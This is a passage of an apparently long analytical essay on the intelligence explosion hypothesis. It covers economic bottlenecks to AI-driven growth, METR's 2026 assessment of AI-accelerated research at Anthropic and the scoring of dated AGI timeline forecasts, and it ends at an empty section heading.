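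The two versions differ in whether they assume that researchers need more computing power for experiments as the largest models grow. If small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models, the first version is closer to the truth. Companies could find out by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers, extra computing power or both. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make them cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If they expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest the two are complements.

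### Why the economy might lag behind

Even if AI research avoids every bottleneck, the rest of the economy has its own. Thorstad treats claims about economic growth as separate from, and weaker than, the singularity hypothesis he rejects. He considers them highly contentious but worth taking seriously, and refers readers to the economist William Nordhaus (2021).

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) model AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, summarise the 2019 paper's conclusion that tasks that resist automation may hold back growth, but growth could still explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, follow the 2019 paper in using "growth explosion" to mean either that the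 growth rate keeps rising without limit or that output reaches infinity by a particular date.

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet.

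Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula above gives the same figure if the inputs that AI can't replace have a weight of 50% and σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives in discussing Jones's model. GDP would double if σ were 0.5 and become 16 times as large if σ were 0.8. The calculation shows how much weak links could limit growth, but it is hard to know how well tasks will substitute for one another in an economy where machines do all the cognitive work.

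Jones and Tonetti estimate from historical data that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 wouldn't have happened. When they project this pattern forward, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaved like the computer industry, which has automated unusually quickly, incomes would become infinite around 2060, but only once machines had taken over the last weak links.

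These figures are preliminary, because they depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated each year. The gap between the two projections is more informative than either number. Weak links limit growth if AI resembles past automation, but advocates expect it to be different. Bayesian Investor, for example, expects AI to be more general than earlier machines and to automate work sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

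AI capabilities could also explode while the economy grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which increase economic output but don't feed back into AI research. An AI system could therefore become very good at writing efficient code, and help make the next system better at it, without learning much about running a hospital.

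Algorithms keep improving at an accelerating rate only if the total elasticity E is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same threshold to broad capabilities, but add a term for how the response of these capabilities changes as algorithms improve. Suppose E is 1.3, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.4% less responsive to further gains. The sum is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down even though algorithms improve faster and faster. This could happen if the skills that other jobs require depend on data that AI companies can't easily get.

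AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remains slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That fits the idea that broad capabilities lag behind narrow ones, but companies may also be slow to adopt new tools. A narrow explosion might also become broad. A system optimizing only for its score on a research benchmark might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would be useful in almost every field.

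Slow economic growth wouldn't make AI safe. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain. Someone could use an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if the system had added little to GDP.

### Chips, power and money

Engineers already make transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, according to Thorstad. Putting more energy through a circuit can overheat it, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These problems limit how much better each chip can get, but companies can still use more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months.

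Training compute has grown even faster, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, though there are few reliable figures since 2024. At a factor of 4.5, the share of the world's AI computing capacity that the largest training runs use would double roughly every two years. That can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

AI data centres also need electricity and land. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Some may go ahead elsewhere, but finding a new site takes time.

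Funding could also be a bottleneck. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of their spending. Investors may lose patience, and they can't pay for more than the economy produces. If spending started at 1% of a country's GDP and tripled every year, it would exceed GDP in a little over four years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP". It would happen later if AI made the economy grow much faster, but weak links could prevent that growth.

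### How advocates can answer

Advocates can reply that better AI earns more money, which buys computing power and data to improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, these economic loops add to the feedback from software. If software contributes 0.7 and the loops from investment contribute 0.4, the total is 1.1, and AI progress accelerates even though software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

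A single company doesn't have to wait for GDP to grow, because it can spend its own revenue or raise more capital, as companies are already doing. One company can also buy more chips without much affecting their price, but a whole industry would have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop for reasons like this. An explosion that relies on investment would give governments more time to respond than one that needs only better software.

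Researchers can also adapt to a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size can predict what happens in the largest models, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as the thousandfold saving stays the same. But if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments, the saving grows and compute becomes less of a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues' finding suggests, however, that many good ideas work only in large models, so small experiments might lead automated researchers to discard some of the best ones.

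The reply that concedes most to the critics is that an explosion could be very large before it stalls. In the slow-step example, research can never go more than ten times as fast, but that is still a decade of work in a year, which is enough for the weak singularity hypothesis. To reject that hypothesis too, critics have to show that AI won't be able to automate a large part of AI research. If AI can't speed up half of the work, research can never go more than twice as fast as it does now.

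## What do measurements of AI-assisted AI research show?

To show that an intelligence explosion has begun, someone would have to measure AI progress getting faster and show that AI caused the change, because a company can also speed up by buying chips faster or hiring more people. Even that would not be enough, because AI might give research a single, lasting speedup. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising without extra chips or people.

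Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge AI-assisted AI research from public benchmarks and what AI companies chose to disclose. Anthropic then let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine its internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

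According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen key staff. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

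The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, is that a five-point increase corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

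The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

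Anthropic's progress may have sped up for good, or it may have jumped only once. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 20 in one year. The next year's rise should be 10 again if one unusually good model brought the extra points, but 20 if the underlying pace has doubled. Thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived.

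METR's data include newer models that make a lasting change more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Adding these models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model.

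METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, doesn't account for the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic uses more compute each year, but its training compute didn't start growing faster when its progress sped up.

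AI's contribution to the change is harder to estimate. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but warns that the number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3 times, AI would account for only about 0.24 of the extra 0.3.

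METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas.

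The evidence for the 80% figure is also the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

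Thezvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it can publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers have some reason to trust METR, because exaggerating would damage its reputation, but they can't treat unseen evidence as further support for a particular number.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. A year without significant bottlenecks also wouldn't tell us much about the next five years.

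The finding covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. Choosing a research direction is a messy task, so AI could improve quickly on the index without getting much better at the part of research that people still do. METR also gives reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

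### How much faster are the researchers?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. According to the Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees voted by emoji reaction, without much thought, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

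Other estimates are much lower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a METR study in which AI sped up coding by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was a factor of 4. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses 2 as his own median estimate.

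Records of what people produce avoid the problem of self-reporting but have other problems. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa 2026). He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

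Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks a gain of about tenfold is plausible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she explains why researchers might have to become that much faster for overall progress to double.

Capabilities grow because companies use more training compute and because algorithms improve. Suppose each contributed one unit of growth a year in the past. Doubling the pace would then require four units a year instead of two. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute the other three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

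Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Doubling the labour alone then produces 1.4 times as much progress, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

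As Cotra says, this fits the staff's estimate of 12 surprisingly well, but the match is weak support for either number. Her estimate depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, with labour and experiments still equally important, even unlimited labour could only double the rate at which algorithms improve, so a threefold gain would be impossible. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, then a shortage of experimental compute can't have limited Anthropic that much, unless AI also helped it get more out of each experiment.

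### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

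In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

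"Less than two" and "about two" can both describe 1.97, but they give readers very different impressions. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

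In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. According to Thezvi, the estimate in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 was a speed-up of at least 1.5. In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a filing on 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

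An expected doubling in the pace of progress is enough to meet the policy's threshold, even if no doubling has been measured. Cotra reasonably reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the policy compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compares it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

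McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

### Why the public evidence looks steadier

Naam, writing in September before METR's assessment, saw no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that the best public ECI score grew by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Noahpinion, writing after METR's assessment, still described progress on the public index as steady and rapid.

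The public trend and METR's finding can both be right, because the best public score comes from whichever company is ahead at the time and leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic could therefore double its pace for a year without much effect on the public trend. If the acceleration is real, public scores should rise faster once Anthropic releases the models that METR included. If they don't, that would be evidence that AECI overstated the change or that Anthropic held its best models back.

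Naam's other evidence is about how well AI works alone. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, its models could complete tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and July's results were similar to the January–July average. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours with the same reliability. Based on ECI scores, Naam expects that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would manage about four hours on METR's tasks, 16 times as long as in OpenAI's records. He also points out that Anthropic's chart of AI's role in its research reported no tasks that AI had completed autonomously.

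This is good evidence that AI in mid-2026 couldn't run a research project without people. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped by assisting researchers, and an assistant can save a lot of time even if it needs correcting every 15 minutes.

Noahpinion summarises a different objection from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

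Rising costs don't rule out acceleration. If a company triples its research spending in a year while the cost of each ECI point rises by half, it gains twice as many points as it did the year before. If its spending then stopped growing and the cost kept rising, its progress would slow down. Garicano and Imas's finding is therefore a reason to doubt that progress would sustain itself, but not that it has sped up.

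### Why a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining

Naam thinks the feedback loop from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a paper published the same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is much closer to that point. In their calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents arrived.

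At 14 points a year, a gain of 15% per point would make research about seven times as productive each year, and a gain of 9% a little over three times. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so without more chips and people, even a threefold gain would not keep progress at its current pace, let alone cause an explosion.

If 15% is enough for one point to produce one more, 9% produces about 0.6 of a point. Each further gain is smaller than the last, and the total comes to about 2.5 points, including the original one. AI's help more than doubles the gain, but the process still depends on the original point, which came from people or additional compute.

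The same arithmetic gives the long-run pace of progress. Let the strength of the loop be the number of further points that each point produces, and suppose that human labour and compute keep growing at constant rates. The pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − strength) times what it would be without AI's help:

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
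| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

A loop with half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration can therefore double the pace of AI progress permanently. The new pace would be steady, and it would fall if the company stopped adding people and chips. So the doubling METR reports doesn't by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

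If Naam measures the loop in the same way, his estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress at most 25% faster than without AI. If METR's central figures are right, progress is 1.9 times the old pace and would be about 1.2 times without AI's contribution, so AI has raised it by a factor of about 1.6. That corresponds to a strength of about 0.4, which is above Naam's estimate and below Cunningham and colleagues'.

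This comparison is rough because the formula describes the pace of progress after it has settled, and Anthropic's pace may not have settled. When AI suddenly becomes more useful, progress can be faster for a while than it will be in the long run. But if the loop is getting stronger, the current pace understates the future pace. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

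The 15% and 9% figures could also be wrong. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which vary widely. The 15% depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of this rate for AI development as a whole, which range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10 a year. Faster improvement would mean larger returns to research and, other things equal, a lower threshold. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for research.

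They suggest that companies could narrow this down by publishing data such as the training compute of recent models, research spending by type, and the share of technical advances that came from AI. Anthropic showed METR data resembling some of this, then removed it from the public version.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that an extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. She still considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

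Someone could arrive at such a date by assuming that progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic now makes about two years of progress, measured at its old pace, in each calendar year. Suppose its pace doubles again each time it completes another of these old-pace years. The next one takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, so on paper the whole series fits into 12 months. If the pace instead doubles after every two old-pace years, the series takes 24 months. If the pace stays the same, Anthropic will make about two old-pace years of progress in the next calendar year.

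METR has measured one change of pace, and a single change is consistent with all three cases. To tell which case holds, we would need to know how much harder it is to double the pace again.

On Cotra's own assumptions about researchers, it is a lot harder. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the additional progress, and the labour required rises with the square of how fast they improve:

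| Overall pace compared with the old one | How fast algorithms must improve | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times as fast | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times as fast | 225 times |

Each doubling of the pace requires about five times as much labour as the last, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity has doubled in a few months. On the generous assumption that these reports are accurate and the figure keeps doubling every four months, the labour multiple would take about ten months to go from 9 to 49, and almost another nine to reach 225.

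In that case, Anthropic would reach four times its old pace in the second half of 2027. This would be extraordinary, and probably enough to satisfy the weak singularity hypothesis, but it is much slower than the naive extrapolation. Cotra could reply that better AI should shorten the doubling time, which is possible because companies can run more copies as well as better ones. But the time needed to train each new model would limit this effect, and so would any shortage of chips for experiments.

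The extrapolation also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks leads to superintelligence. Even after several years' worth of AECI progress at the old pace, AI might still be weak at deciding which problems are worth studying, and its score would hardly reflect this weakness.

A second acceleration would be much better evidence of the compounding that Cotra describes than the first. If Anthropic's models were improving at four times the old rate by late 2027, and its compute and staff had grown no faster than before, the change would be hard to explain as a one-off benefit of a useful assistant. If the models were still improving at about twice the old rate, AI would have made research much faster without setting off that compounding.

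## How have dated predictions fared, and what probabilities do researchers give now?

In late 2027, readers will be able to check whether Anthropic's pace has doubled again. Few predictions about the singularity are this easy to check, because most forecasters gave no probability or described the event in too little detail.

### What it takes to score a prediction

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Confidence therefore improves a score only when it is justified. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster privately thinks an event has a 70% chance, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming to be certain it will happen gives 0.30.

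A forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether the event happened, and researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them think it already exists. If a forecaster had given AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2026, the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.04 according to about a fifth of these researchers and 0.64 according to most of the others.

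Company leaders often make predictions too vague to settle. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That deadline has passed, but people can still argue over whether he was right, because AI beats everyone on some tests and gets some simple tasks wrong. Amodei has until the end of 2027, but "broadly" and "almost all" will leave room for the same argument.

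### The old dates

Good's forecast failed, because nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was also wrong when he predicted in 1965, the year of Good's paper, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Vinge's 1993 paper opens with the claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. On a plain reading this failed, though a defender could say that "means" covers only the hardware. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, though that was much the safer half of the prediction, and the 2030 half is still open.

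Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, and both predictions are still open. The first is much easier to judge than the second, which has no agreed procedure for settling it. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They agreed that three judges would each interview every candidate for two hours.

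Kurzweil's predictions for earlier years offer some indirect evidence. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 and judged more than half of them false. This is a reason to distrust his detailed pictures of daily life, but a weaker reason to distrust his dates for AI, because he could be wrong about how people use computers and still be right about how powerful computers become.

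In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction was made. A popular joke says that people tend to choose a date just within their own lifetimes, but Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which critics have often cited as proof that expertise is worthless here.

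That last finding came from a mistake. AI Impacts later discovered that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, which recorded how people had argued for their dates, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ, and people who worked on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. This doesn't show that specialists know more, because people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

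The tendency to predict AI in 15 to 25 years remains after the correction, which is a reason for caution about today's estimates. It doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong, though. If AI does arrive, the people who said "twenty years" twenty years earlier will have been right, even though their predictions sounded the same as the wrong ones.

### When experts expected too little

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

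The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. AI had already made more than four fifths of the gain expected for the year, with over seven months left. The result did not exceed the medians, since 3.1 hours is less than 3.4. Naam's later estimate of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed them, but he inferred it from other benchmark scores.

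The same panel's longer-term forecast looks more likely to be wrong. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of completing eight-hour tasks at this reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result. Even if each doubling took a full year, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

AI researchers have been revising their dates in the same direction. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016, asking when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It calls this high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which the respondents, taken together, put the chance at 50%:

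- 2016 survey: 2061
- 2022 survey: 2059
- 2023 survey: 2047
- December 2024 survey, published in September 2026: 2042

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, and the predicted date moved earlier. It would have moved later if researchers had simply kept saying "twenty years". The revisions show only that researchers now think their earlier forecasts were too cautious, and nobody will know whether they were until the event happens or 2061 arrives without it. The 18-year wait also falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common.

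The AI Futures Project, which expects powerful AI unusually soon, has been surprised as well. In August 2026 its most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has now reached the 1.7 figure. If they are right, the August forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score.

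### The current numbers

Lifland and colleagues now forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions. The first is about "weakly general" AI, which must, among other things, do well on a mathematics exam and learn an old video game. For the second, harder question, a system must also withstand long questioning by judges and assemble a complicated model car.

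| Source | Who forecast, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI Futures Project staff, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | The same | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
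| Metaculus | About 1,900 users, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | Median October 2032 |
| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
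| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |

The dates in the first and last rows are 71 years apart, and much of that gap comes from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one profession, which it can practise entirely on a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. High-level machine intelligence also covers physical tasks, so it requires very good robots.

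Definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts, because the 2042 date for tasks and the 2098 date for occupations come from the same survey. An occupation is made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why, though the different definitions and questions probably contribute. Researchers may picture a list of separate tasks when asked about tasks, and a world without human surgeons or teachers when asked about occupations. Respondents' dates depend heavily on how the question is asked, so neither date alone represents what "experts believe".

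A single year also hides how unsure respondents are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions from the 2023 survey and reporting a range. This gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the same survey, reports a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, only four years after the survey, and a 50% chance by 2047.

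These forecasts also depend on conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. If we treat the median answers as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much, and AI Impacts asks researchers to suppose that science continues without major disruption. Neither forecast would be wrong if governments agreed to a long pause next year, because neither covers that case.

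The forecasters also differ. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and 10% replied. Its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers see unreleased models, but their money and reputations also depend on fast progress. The survey data were 21 months old at publication. A handful of people at the AI Futures Project, who study rapid AI progress for a living, made their forecasts days after reading METR's assessment, which neither survey's respondents could have seen.

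Even so, the forecasts in the top and bottom halves of the table reflect a real disagreement. AI could automate AI research in 2027 and still take until 2050 to match professionals in every other office job, but only if automated research didn't set off an intelligence explosion.

### How firm is 2027?

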